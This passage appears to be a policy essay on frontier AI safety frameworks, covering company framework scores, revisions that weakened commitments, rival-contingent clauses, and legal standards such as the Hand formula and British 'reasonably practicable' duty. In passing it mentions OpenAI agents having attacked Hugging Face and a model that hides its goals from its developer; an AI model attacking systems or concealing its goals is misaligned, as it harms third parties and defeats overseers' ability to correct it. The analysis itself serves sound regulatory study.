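| Risk analysis | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 51% |

Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and eight of the twelve companies scored 20% or less. No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of the severity and probability of harm. None set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. All twelve scored 0% on committing to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. Within risk treatment, companies scored lowest on safeguards against losing control of a model, with a median of 6%.

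These scores are low partly because the benchmark is explicitly aspirational. Industries such as aviation also had decades of accidents to learn from. Ziosi and colleagues add that international risk standards are often abstract, predate general-purpose models and change slowly, so a poor match with them is not always the company's fault.

This objection applies much less to the last column of the table, which combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion into one hypothetical framework. That framework would score 51%, nearly three times the median, using only text that some company has already published. It would score 75% in governance because board committees, risk officers and audits are old ideas that few AI developers have written into their frameworks. A drafter can require a company to explain why it lacks a commitment that a competitor has made. However, the whole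 industry may be missing something, as it seems to be with unknown risks, and comparing companies with each other would not reveal it.

The authors read the low ceiling for risk analysis, 28%, as a possible sign that good methods don't exist yet. But that figure looks too low. OpenAI alone scores 28% in that group, and on one of the group's criteria, thresholds for the security of model weights, OpenAI has 10% and the Emirati company G42 has 90%. Combining the best scores should therefore give more than 28%. Good methods may still be lacking, but the 28% figure is weak evidence of that.

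A higher score does not mean a safer company, as the paper acknowledges, because only the frameworks were graded. A company with excellent private practice scores badly if its document is thin, and a company that ignores a good document still scores well. The paper's example of poor follow-through is again xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a published summary of a model's testing) after committing to share evaluation results. The grading also checked whether a commitment exists but could not judge its quality, so a threshold set far too high can still earn most of the marks. The pathogen quiz, with its threshold of "more than 90", would probably score better on measurable thresholds than most of the real frameworks.

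Other comparisons confirm that a company's documents can differ from its practice. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a rating that also counts research and other conduct, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. OpenAI's framework understated what the company did. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, found only illustrative examples of safeguards in the framework, but recorded that OpenAI released GPT-5 with several layers of real protection against biological and chemical misuse, including live monitoring and action against accounts.

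SaferAI also has an interest in the results, because it helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The study discloses this and publishes its reasoning, so a sceptical reader can check those scores.

Anyone applying an adequacy test should therefore ask for more evidence if the score is low, and not stop asking just because it is high. The study does show clearly how little an outsider can check. If a company has not written down what it will do at a threshold, nobody can later establish that it failed to do it.

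### Commitments that companies later weakened

Two of the twelve companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were grading them, and both lost marks. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. It had promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency, but now says only that it "may notify" them. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for the acceleration of AI research, such as reaching twice the 2020–2024 pace. The third version compares the pace with "historical rates" and gives no multiple. The second version also named three internal councils that would review decisions, while the third refers to an "appropriate governance function".

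Neither company explained these changes clearly. They may have learned something, or they may have wanted to simplify a public document while keeping stricter rules internally. Outsiders cannot tell which, and that is a good argument for requiring a change log.

Anthropic publishes a record of every revision to its safety framework since 2023, which shows how much a framework can change without any single dramatic step. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months' worth of improvements to six. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer between its tests and its thresholds, because the science could not support a precise number. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

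In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wants to steal the weights, from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. ASL-3 was the stricter of the two sets of safeguards it had defined in detail. According to Anthropic, it first activated those safeguards in the same month, so it relaxed the requirement at about the time the requirement began to apply. It explained that the biological threats behind the standard involve large numbers of people getting round a public model's safeguards, and that a few employees capable of theft would add little to that. The argument seems reasonable, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when the company had nothing to gain from it.

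The largest change came on 24 February 2026, with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy had until then paired levels of capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and that Anthropic had committed to pause if it lacked those safeguards. Firstpost quotes the company as saying it would "no longer abide by its commitment" to pause or delay, even when a model's abilities exceeded its safety measures.

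The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic publishes its roadmap of safety goals, but the goals are "not hard commitments". It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace all of its research staff at a comparable cost or that double the pace of AI progress.

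1. Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

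Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Commercial pressure to release would be greatest in that situation, which is arguably also the most likely one. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparison with rivals, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Since April 2026 the policy has also stated that the company may pause in other cases, though "may" has the weakness described above.

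Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reports. The company also found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic also doubted that any company could reach the highest level of security without government help.

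The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such promise by an AI developer worthless. The critics have a good case on the central fact, which is that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before that promise had led it to pause. Anthropic itself writes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while rivals without protections push ahead, "has not yet arisen".

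Anthropic considered keeping its safety levels but defining the higher ones so that compliance would be easy. That would have been the usual kind of paper compliance, and Anthropic rejected it because it would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. A company that quietly did this could have kept the word "pause" in its policy and had a better public image. A legal test that punished every visible retreat would push companies to weaken their standards quietly instead.

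SB 53 is a weak check on such a change, whatever one thinks of the change itself. If a developer made the same revision to its statutory framework, a justification like Anthropic's, or even a far worse one, would easily satisfy the law.

The collective action argument against one company binding itself alone is an equally good argument for the law to bind all of them. Anthropic accepts this, and comes close to requesting an adequacy standard when it writes that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. The advocacy group ARI makes the same case more bluntly. Its *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years, and that no external standard prevented this.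 It also claims that no law anywhere requires adequate practices, which is a fair description of US frontier AI statutes but overlooks Article 55 of the EU's AI Act.

A company can revise its safety framework without weakening it. On 18 August 2026, weeks after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both events as reasons to strengthen its safeguards throughout training. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its framework, and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had paused some internal training, held back a model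 called GPT-6.1 Astra and begun to require safety cases. These are the company's own claims, but giving up a product launch is expensive and hard to fake. Revising a framework just as a model nears a threshold is suspicious, but in this case the revision seems to have accompanied more caution.

### Clauses that depend on a rival's behaviour

Several companies have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor does without them. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder notes that OpenAI may do this only if overall levels of risk do not increase. OpenAI presented the same revision as a tightening in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which refers to stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently minimising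 a risk.

Some safety policies can require less of a developer when competitors' models already pose similar risks. Stelling and colleagues found that the third version of Google DeepMind's policy allows the company to weigh how much risk its model adds to what competitors already impose. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a second model with the same ability may never reach it. Under Anthropic's old policy, if a competitor lacked equivalent safeguards, the added risk from Anthropic would be small and the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". The pause commitment that Anthropic gave up in 2026 was therefore never quite as unconditional as the company's later summary suggests.

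The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for one company at a time but fails when every company relies on it. If criminals can already use an unprotected model, a company that protects a similar one may lose customers without making anyone safer. In an invented example, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% if neither of two companies offers an unprotected model, and 10% if one or both do. Company A releases one. Company B follows, and can truthfully say that it has not increased the overall risk, which was already 10%. Company A can now say the same about keeping its model on sale, because B's is available anyway. Together they have raised the risk by nine percentage points, although each can calculate that its own model adds nothing.

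OpenAI's condition does not prevent this, since B met it. A clause would be safer if it lapsed when the rival restored its safeguards, and if the company had to notify a regulator before using it. A legal test could go further and measure each company's risk as if no other unprotected model existed. That would remove the loophole, but it would sometimes require a safeguard that does little good until others adopt it too.

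### Evidence from older fields

US employers answered a vague legal duty with paperwork before AI companies did. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination but did not clearly define what employers had to do to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), which drew on a survey of 346 organisations, the sociologist of law Lauren Edelman described how employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. These showed attention to the law, whether or not hiring and promotion changed. She argued that employers are most likely to respond this way when a law is ambiguous, regulates procedure more than results and is weakly enforced. The state frontier AI laws have at least the first two features.

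Edelman's later work suggests that courts may not correct the problem. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), she and four colleagues analysed 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges became more willing over time to treat the existence of a grievance procedure or policy as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether it worked. Employers had in effect helped to define the law that bound them. This process may have started at a more advanced stage in frontier AI, because legislators took the framework itself from the companies. Edelman did not claim that such structures are always ineffective. An equal-opportunity office can come to have staff who believe in its purpose and push for change from inside, and the same could happen in an AI company's safety team.

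Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, extended the criticism to corporate compliance programmes in general. US law often treats a company more leniently if it has one. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), she argued that there was little evidence that these programmes deterred misconduct and that many served as window-dressing. In her view, this harms the public in two ways, because companies spend heavily on programmes that do not work and the law punishes them too lightly for the misconduct the programmes fail to prevent. Lawyers and consultants who sell compliance services benefit. Her article draws on other people's research and reports no new measurements. Few people had tested the question well by 2003, so the lack of good evidence that programmes work does not show that they fail.

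Cary Coglianese and David Lazer gave the more hopeful account in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They examined laws that require a company to plan but don't dictate the equipment or the final result. Under some food-safety rules, for example, a processor must find the points where contamination could enter and decide how to control them. They concluded that such laws make sense when companies differ too much for one rule to fit all and the regulator cannot easily measure the outcome. Both conditions hold for frontier AI. Coglianese and Lazer also saw that a company that would lose money by acting on an honest plan has reason to write a poor one, or to write a good one and ignore it, so the regulator has to be able to judge plans and check what companies do with them.

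Lori Bennear tested whether planning duties change anything. In the 1990s, fourteen US states had laws that made factories plan how to prevent toxic pollution. Most required little more than the plan. For *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), she used data on about 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared how releases changed at plants in those states with how they changed elsewhere. Releases fell by about 30% more where planning was compulsory, and the effect lasted for roughly six years before it faded. (These figures, and the sample sizes given for Edelman's studies, should be checked in the original papers before anyone relies on them.)

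This result is the best reason not to dismiss framework laws as mere show. A 30% reduction is large for a law that set no limit on pollution. The plants reported their own releases, however, and pounds of chemicals are only a rough guide to harm, since some chemicals are far more toxic than others. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that a duty to plan can never do more than produce plans.

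Whether the effect of planning carries over to AI depends on why it happened. A plausible explanation is that planning made managers look for waste, and that much of what they found saved money as well as reducing pollution. That would also explain why the effect faded, because the cheap improvements run out. A frontier developer may have some cheap improvements to find too. While writing a framework, it could discover that nobody is responsible for a known security hole, and fix it at little cost. But delaying a model for six months to build better safeguards saves a company no money, and planning alone is unlikely to make a company do it.

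Bennear could count releases because every plant had to report them each year to a public inventory, with or without a planning law. No such number exists for the chance that a model will help someone cause a catastrophe. The yearly count of catastrophes would very probably be zero whether SB 53 cut that chance by 30% or not at all. Neither a rise in framework scores nor several years without a catastrophe can therefore settle whether the law is working. Anyone judging a developer has to look for more direct evidence of the risk, such as how its safeguards performed when skilled people tried to break them.

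## Choosing how demanding the test should be

A regulator or court with good evidence about a developer's safeguards still has to decide how much the developer should have done. Almost any safety programme could be stricter at extra cost, so an adequacy standard needs a point at which the developer may stop. Older fields of law set that point in three main ways. Under the duty of reasonable care, a company may leave out a precaution that costs more than it saves. British safety law allows this only if the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Some US laws on nuclear power, toxic substances at work and pollution limit or bar the consideration of cost.

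These approaches can give different answers about the same safeguard. In a hypothetical case, a developer could pay $40 million once for a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion harm from 0.4% to 0.2%. The expected saving is 0.2% of $10 billion, or $20 million a year. The developer decides not to buy it. For now, the example assumes that everyone accepts these figures, though in practice they would argue mainly about the probabilities.

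### Reasonable care

The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 a tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines of some barges in New York Harbor, and soon afterwards the barges broke loose. One of them, the Anna C, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and it sank with its cargo. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had gone ashore the evening before. The court had to decide whether his absence made the barge's owner partly to blame.

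Judge Learned Hand reviewed about a century of cases on absent bargees and found no general rule. He thought there could be none, because a barge owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the seriousness of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L.

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He reasoned that a storm or a crowded harbour increases the danger, but also that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He concluded that, in a busy wartime harbour, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The court deliberately decided no more than that, and it left the owner to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

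The Hand formula is attractive for frontier AI because a court can apply it to a safeguard that nobody had thought of when the legislature wrote the law, and because the duty it imposes grows as models become more dangerous. California's finding that developers should take "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks expresses much the same idea.

Economists usually compare the extra cost of a precaution with the extra harm it prevents, which matters when a safeguard removes only part of a risk. In the $40 million example, the expected loss without the safeguard (P times L) is 0.4% of $10 billion, or $40 million, the same as the safeguard's cost (B). But the safeguard prevents only half of that loss, so its $40 million cost should be compared with $20 million. Over one year, simple balancing therefore lets the developer leave the safeguard out.

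A developer might also argue in its defence that no competitor uses the safeguard. Judge Learned Hand rejected that argument in the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. The trial judge found the tugs unseaworthy because they had no radio receivers. With a receiver, each crew could have heard the weather warnings in time to take shelter.

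*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that going without a receiver was common practice, but the tugs' owner was still liable. Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but added that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. The Second Circuit held that some precautions are so imperative that an owner has no excuse for omitting them, even if everyone else omits them.

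The rule in *The T. J. Hooper*, that common practice is not a complete defence, matters more in frontier AI than in shipping. If hundreds of tug owners independently decide that a device is not worth buying, their agreement is some evidence that they are right. Frontier developers are few, they watch one another closely, and several have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a rival does without them. Common practice among a dozen companies may be one company's decision that the others copied. A drafter who wants to rely on the rule should probably write it into the statute, by providing that common practice is evidence of adequacy but never a complete defence. Judge Hand, who wrote *The T. J. Hooper*, did not always dismiss custom. In *Carroll Towing* he left open whether custom should decide if a bargee had to stay aboard at night.

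Kierans and his co-authors use the same case law to argue that voluntary AI standards, such as the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, may already carry legal force. A court could treat such a standard as evidence of what a reasonable developer does. This helps a claimant if the standard is demanding, but a developer can defend itself more easily by showing that it followed a recognised standard that is vague.

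In *The T. J. Hooper*, the court faulted a tug owner for failing to adopt radio receivers, which were new but available to buy. Faulting an AI developer for failing to invent a safeguard would be a much larger step. Developers can adopt established security measures against theft of model weights, but there may not yet be a working safeguard against a model that hides its goals from its developer. Reasonable care could still require the company to delay or restrict such a model, but a court would then have to estimate the cost of delay, which is much harder than finding the price of a radio.

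### So far as is reasonably practicable

British safety law starts from the same comparison but gives extra weight to safety. The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every "travelling road", an underground passage miners used to get about. An owner who failed to do so was liable unless it could prove that securing them had not been reasonably practicable.

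Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. It could escape liability only by showing a gross disproportion between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

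Under *Edwards*, a mine owner cannot justify omitting a precaution by showing that its cost is somewhat above its benefit. The owner also has to prove its case, whereas in ordinary negligence the injured person normally has to show that the defendant was careless. An owner that had never compared the cost with the benefit would find it hard to win.

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, has had to turn "gross" into something inspectors can use. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* compares the ratio of a measure's cost to its benefit with a "disproportion factor". If the ratio is higher than the factor, the company may leave the measure out. The factor starts at just above 1 and rises with the risk.

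HSE has no formula for choosing the factor, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance on it. Inspectors use rules of thumb that HSE traces to its submission to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. These figures are HSE's working practice, and a court could reject them.

In the $40 million example, the safeguard costs twice its yearly benefit. With a disproportion factor of 3, the developer would have to spend up to $60 million to save $20 million, so it must install the safeguard it could omit under simple balancing. A factor of 10 would raise the ceiling to $200 million.

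The result also depends on what the company may count as a cost. On several points, HSE takes positions that would matter to an AI developer:

- The company's ability to pay is irrelevant. A small developer would get no discount because it is short of money.
- Only the company's own costs count. A developer could not add the benefits that the public would miss if a useful model came out late.
- Income that is merely postponed counts only for the interest lost on it. A developer could not claim three months' revenue as the cost of a three-month delay if it would earn that revenue later. It could reply that customers who go to a rival in the meantime may never come back, and that would often be true.
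- Where several options pass, the company must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper and only slightly worse.
- A cost-benefit analysis cannot justify falling short of established good practice unless the alternative is clearly at least as effective. HSE also warns that even a universal practice in an industry may not be good enough, which is close to what Hand held in *The T. J. Hooper*.

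Excluding the public's lost benefits is the most debatable of these positions. A guard on a machine rarely deprives anyone outside the factory of anything important, but a delayed AI model might have helped find a medicine. A drafter could reasonably let a regulator consider such benefits. But every developer would then claim them, and large speculative benefits can outweigh the case for almost any safeguard.

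Reasonable practicability also does little to stop an activity altogether. HSE accepts that it could not reject a design if the essence of the business were impossible without that design, although it expects such cases to be rare. A developer might argue that releasing its model weights to everyone is the essence of its business. The duty would then govern how it released them, and another rule would have to determine whether it could release them at all.

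British regulators use limits to decide how demanding to be. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions. An unacceptable risk rules out the activity whatever its benefits, barring exceptional circumstances. A tolerable risk is one that people accept in return for some benefit, provided the company has reduced it as far as reasonably practicable. A broadly acceptable risk is so small that inspectors usually ask for nothing more.

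| Risk | HSE's indicative boundary |
|---|---|
| Death of a worker, unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Death of a member of the public, unacceptable above | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Death of either, broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| One accident that kills 50 or more people, unacceptable above | 1 in 5,000 a year |

HSE calls these figures guidelines to interpret with common sense, and notes that the limits for individual deaths "rarely bite" because most industries do much better. The last row is the most relevant to AI because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also starts at about 50 deaths or serious injuries. HSE derived that row from industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk "just tolerable" after improvements. HSE warned that the figure might not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam. An AI law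 could copy the method, but it would need its own public decision about what is tolerable.

### Tests that limit or exclude cost

Some US laws require a regulator to reach a certain level of protection before it considers cost. The clearest account is the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), which concerned "backfitting", or ordering changes to a nuclear plant that is already licensed. In 1985 the Commission adopted a rule allowing it to order a backfit only if the benefits justified the costs. The rule made exceptions for plants that posed an undue risk, but the Commission's explanation suggested that it would still consider cost whenever it revised its view of what an undue risk was.

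The court struck down the rule. The Atomic Energy Act requires the Commission to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and the court held that the Commission may not consider cost when setting or enforcing that level. Adequate protection can still leave some risk. The Commission may order improvements beyond it, and may consider cost when deciding on those, even through a strict cost-benefit analysis. In 1988 the Commission rewrote the rule to exclude cost from "ensuring, defining, or redefining" adequate protection, as the NRC later summarised it, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the new version in 1989.

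US nuclear law and British safety law both set a minimum that companies must meet whatever the cost, and both allow some weighing of cost for improvements beyond it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission may require that the benefits of such an improvement exceed its costs, while a British company must make the improvement unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The *Union of Concerned Scientists* ruling doesn't set the level of safety that counts as adequate. Suppose a regulator decided that adequate protection allowed at most a 0.3% yearly chance of the $10 billion harm. The developer would have to install the $40 million safeguard or find another way to meet that limit, even if the safeguard's price rose to $400 million. If the limit were 0.1%, the safeguard would not be enough, and if it were 0.5%, the developer would already comply. Excluding cost therefore makes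 a test demanding only if whoever sets the level is willing to choose a strict one, and a regulator that is worried about cost but forbidden to mention it can choose a lenient one instead.

US workplace law uses the word "feasible" instead. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires the Secretary of Labor to limit a toxic substance to the level that best protects workers' health "to the extent feasible". Textile companies argued that the government had to weigh costs against benefits before it limited cotton dust in their mills. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981). It gave "feasible" its plain meaning of "capable of being done", and held that the act did not require a cost-benefit analysis because Congress had already weighed the costs and benefits when it chose the word.

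Cost still matters under a feasibility test, because the government has to show that the industry can afford to comply, but it does not have to show that the measure is worth the money. A developer with annual revenue of more than $500 million could presumably pay for the $40 million safeguard, so it would have to install it, even if the safeguard prevented only a hundredth as much harm. However, in a case about benzene the year before, a plurality of the Supreme Court had said that the government must first find a significant risk. A feasibility test can therefore exclude the comparison of cost and benefit without excluding an assessment of risk.

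Pollution law often sets standards by reference to technology. The US Clean Water Act, for example, bases limits for many industrial discharges on the "best available technology economically achievable". The closest equivalent for frontier AI is the "state of the art" duty in the EU's code of practice. An inspector applying such a duty needs to know which safeguards exist and work best, but doesn't need to estimate probabilities. If one developer already runs the $40 million safeguard successfully, the others have to match it.

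A technology duty has a considerable advantage when nobody can measure the risk, but it can be both too strict and too lenient. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives the example of furniture makers who would have to keep their workshops as clean as a medicine factory. A developer of a harmless model could face similarly excessive requirements. But if even the best available safeguards against losing control of a model are poor, a developer could comply by using them while the risk remained high. Companies may also hesitate to prove that an expensive new safeguard works if the law will then require them to use it on every model.

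In both the nuclear and the cotton dust cases, the duty fell on a government body, which then had to turn it into specific requirements for companies. In *Carroll Towing* and *Edwards*, the duty bound the barge owner and the mine owner directly. If a legislature copies the cotton dust law's wording and tells developers to take "all feasible measures", but creates no agency to decide what is feasible, each developer will decide that for itself.

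### When the probability or the period changes

The assessment of the $40 million safeguard changes considerably if the probabilities are ten times higher or lower. This table's last column uses HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 (0.02%) a year, assuming that the $10 billion harm would include at least 50 deaths.

| Yearly chance, before and after | Saving in one year | Simple balancing | Disproportion factor of 3 | Limit of 0.02% |
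|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% to 2% | $200 million | Install | Install | Install, but still far over the limit |
| 0.4% to 0.2% | $20 million | Leave out | Install | Install, but still over the limit |
| 0.04% to 0.02% | $2 million | Leave out | Leave out | Install, and just within the limit |

The disproportion factor changes the answer only in the middle row. In the top row, the risk is high enough that every test requires the safeguard. In the bottom row, the safeguard costs twenty times its expected benefit, so even a factor of 10 would not require it. An absolute limit is the strictest test in every row. It would require the developer to reduce the risk further or stop in the top two rows, and to spend $40 million to prevent an expected $2 million of harm in the bottom row.

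The period over which benefits are counted matters just as much, because the developer pays for the safeguard once but it may work for years. At the original probabilities, it saves $60 million over three years, so simple balancing now requires it. If the company withdraws the model after six months and has no further use for the safeguard, the saving is only $10 million. The cost is then four times the benefit, so a test with a factor of 3 no longer requires the safeguard.

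A chemical plant has a fairly obvious lifetime, which HSE puts at 25 years in its example. An AI model may be on sale for only a few months before it is replaced, and its successor may need the same safeguard. A developer that counts the benefit for each model separately can make almost any lasting safeguard look too expensive. The law should therefore measure the benefit over the safeguard's useful life, including its use on later models. Weight theft is another reason to use a longer period, because a thief can keep using stolen weights after the developer withdraws the model.

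Counting costs and benefits over a longer period doesn't help if the cost recurs. If monitoring uses $40 million of computing power every year and its benefit is worth $20 million a year, it costs twice its benefit whether the period is one year or ten. The computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring is a recurring cost.

### When nobody knows the probability

HSE's worked example shows how much depends on the estimate of probability. An explosion at a hypothetical chemical plant would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Using HSE's 2003 monetary values, which include about £1.3 million for each death, eliminating the risk is worth £9,283. HSE applies a disproportion factor of 10, the most it thinks likely in such a case, and concludes that the company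 might have to spend about £93,000.

That is very little for an accident on this scale. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, the figure would be about £9.3 million. An engineer can defend an estimate of 1 in 100,000 with data on valves, pipes and past explosions. Nobody has comparable data on how likely an AI model is to help someone start an epidemic, and two competent experts could easily differ by a factor of 100. Lawyers could argue for years about whether the disproportion factor should be 3 or 10, but an error that large in the probability would change the answer far more.

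A developer can also lower the estimate by testing badly. The company with the pathogen quiz will find little sign of danger. It can then multiply a tiny probability by a large loss and conclude, under either the Hand formula or the disproportion factor, that it need do nothing more. A numerical limit does not solve this problem, because its precision gives the company a number to aim for, and the company only has to submit an estimate just below it.

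HSE partly addresses this problem by expecting companies to vary the uncertain figures in their calculations, and it notes that some may be wrong by a factor of 3 or more. Unless the company has used the most cautious value, a ratio of cost to benefit that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than this margin is not compelling evidence that it may omit the measure. A company with more uncertain figures therefore has to show a larger disproportion.

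This rule would change the bottom row of the table, where the cost is 20 times the benefit and the disproportion factor is 3. If the probability could be 10 times too low, the developer would have to show that the cost was more than 30 times the benefit, so its calculation doesn't justify leaving the safeguard out. If the probability could be 100 times too low, the ratio would have to exceed 300. At that point a developer has to adopt almost every relevant safeguard it can afford, and the British duty becomes hard to tell apart from a feasibility test.

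This rule has two problems. The probability might just as well be ten times too high, in which case the developer would spend $40 million to prevent an expected $200,000 of harm. The rule would also have no limit if it applied to every imaginable risk, because a company can be uncertain about anything. HSE deals with the second problem by considering only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm. For AI, a regulator could require some evidence that a type of risk is real, such as a test in which a model showed part of the dangerous ability, before counting the company's uncertainty against it. The first problem has no such solution, because a cautious rule will sometimes require too much spending. That seems acceptable when the harm is very large and irreversible, and less so when a company could repair the harm or compensate for it.

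### When the loss is larger than the company

A court applying the Hand formula counts the whole loss, whoever suffers it, but a company deciding what to spend may count only what it could be made to pay. If the developer in the example has assets of $2 billion, the $10 billion harm would bankrupt it, and the other $8 billion would fall on the victims or the public. Halving the chance of the harm saves the company an expected 0.2% of $2 billion, or $4 million a year. It therefore has little financial reason to spend $40 million, even if a court would later say it should have.

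Larger developers could survive a loss of $10 billion, but no company could pay for the damage from a severe pandemic. Kierans and colleagues compare frontier AI with nuclear power, where an accident could also cost more than the industry could pay. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for nuclear accidents at the maximum insurance available to the industry, which helps victims receive some money quickly. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap does not change the actual risk.

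A stricter formula will not solve this problem if the only penalty is damages after a catastrophe. Raising the disproportion factor from 3 to 10 would do little to change the behaviour of a company that would be bankrupt once damages exceeded its assets. Whatever standard a legislature chooses, someone has to be able to enforce it before anyone is hurt. HSE can do this by rejecting a safety case or using its powers to prevent further work. By contrast, someone claiming damages for negligence normally needs to have suffered an injury.

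### Which test best resists trivial measures

The pathogen quiz costs almost nothing and probably has almost no effect on safety. Under a reasonable-care standard, someone who sues the company has to identify a better precaution and show that it was worth its cost, which is possible but difficult because the company holds most of the evidence. Under a numerical limit, the company could even use the quiz to support a low estimate of the risk. A best-available-technology duty would make the quiz's inadequacy obvious if a competitor tested its models properly, but not if every company relied on a similar quiz.

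A feasibility test is the strictest on paper, because the company can't argue that a low probability of harm makes a better safety test unnecessary. It is probably the best protection against token compliance where a capable agency can specify the measures. This approach may be ready to use for model-weight security, but nobody yet knows enough to write the specifications for most other safeguards.

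The British test seems the best choice for a general duty that binds developers directly. A company that had only run the quiz would have to explain why it had not also asked biologists to test the model with a search tool, or added a better filter. Each measure would be cheap compared with a catastrophe, so the company could hardly show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. The test needs HSE's rules on good practice and uncertain estimates to work for frontier AI, as well as a separate limit for risks that no company should take.

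The first drawback is deliberate overspending. In the original example, a factor of 3 makes the developer spend $40 million for a one-year benefit of $20 million, and the extra $20 million might have done more good elsewhere. HSE defends this bias towards safety partly because estimates are imprecise, and partly because society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each. Both reasons apply strongly to catastrophic risk from AI, but they would not justify the same bias for every minor fault in a chatbot.

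The British test also makes the law less predictable. No court has fixed the disproportion factor, so a developer cannot know in advance exactly how much is enough, and two inspectors may disagree. Experience with US nuclear plants shows that a broad standard can produce too little safety and too much expense in the same industry if the people applying it have no consistent method. The first backfit rule, from 1970, allowed the Commission to require changes that gave "substantial, additional protection". The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident complained that the rule had not made the regulator consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement. In 1985 the head of the regulator's own reform task force complained that backfitting had cost consumers billions of dollars and caused "paralyzing delay", and that it might have made some plants less safe.

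The cost would be hardest on smaller developers, because the test would not excuse those who can't afford to meet it. A legislature could help them with public testing facilities or shared research, which would be safer than letting companies with less money take larger risks.

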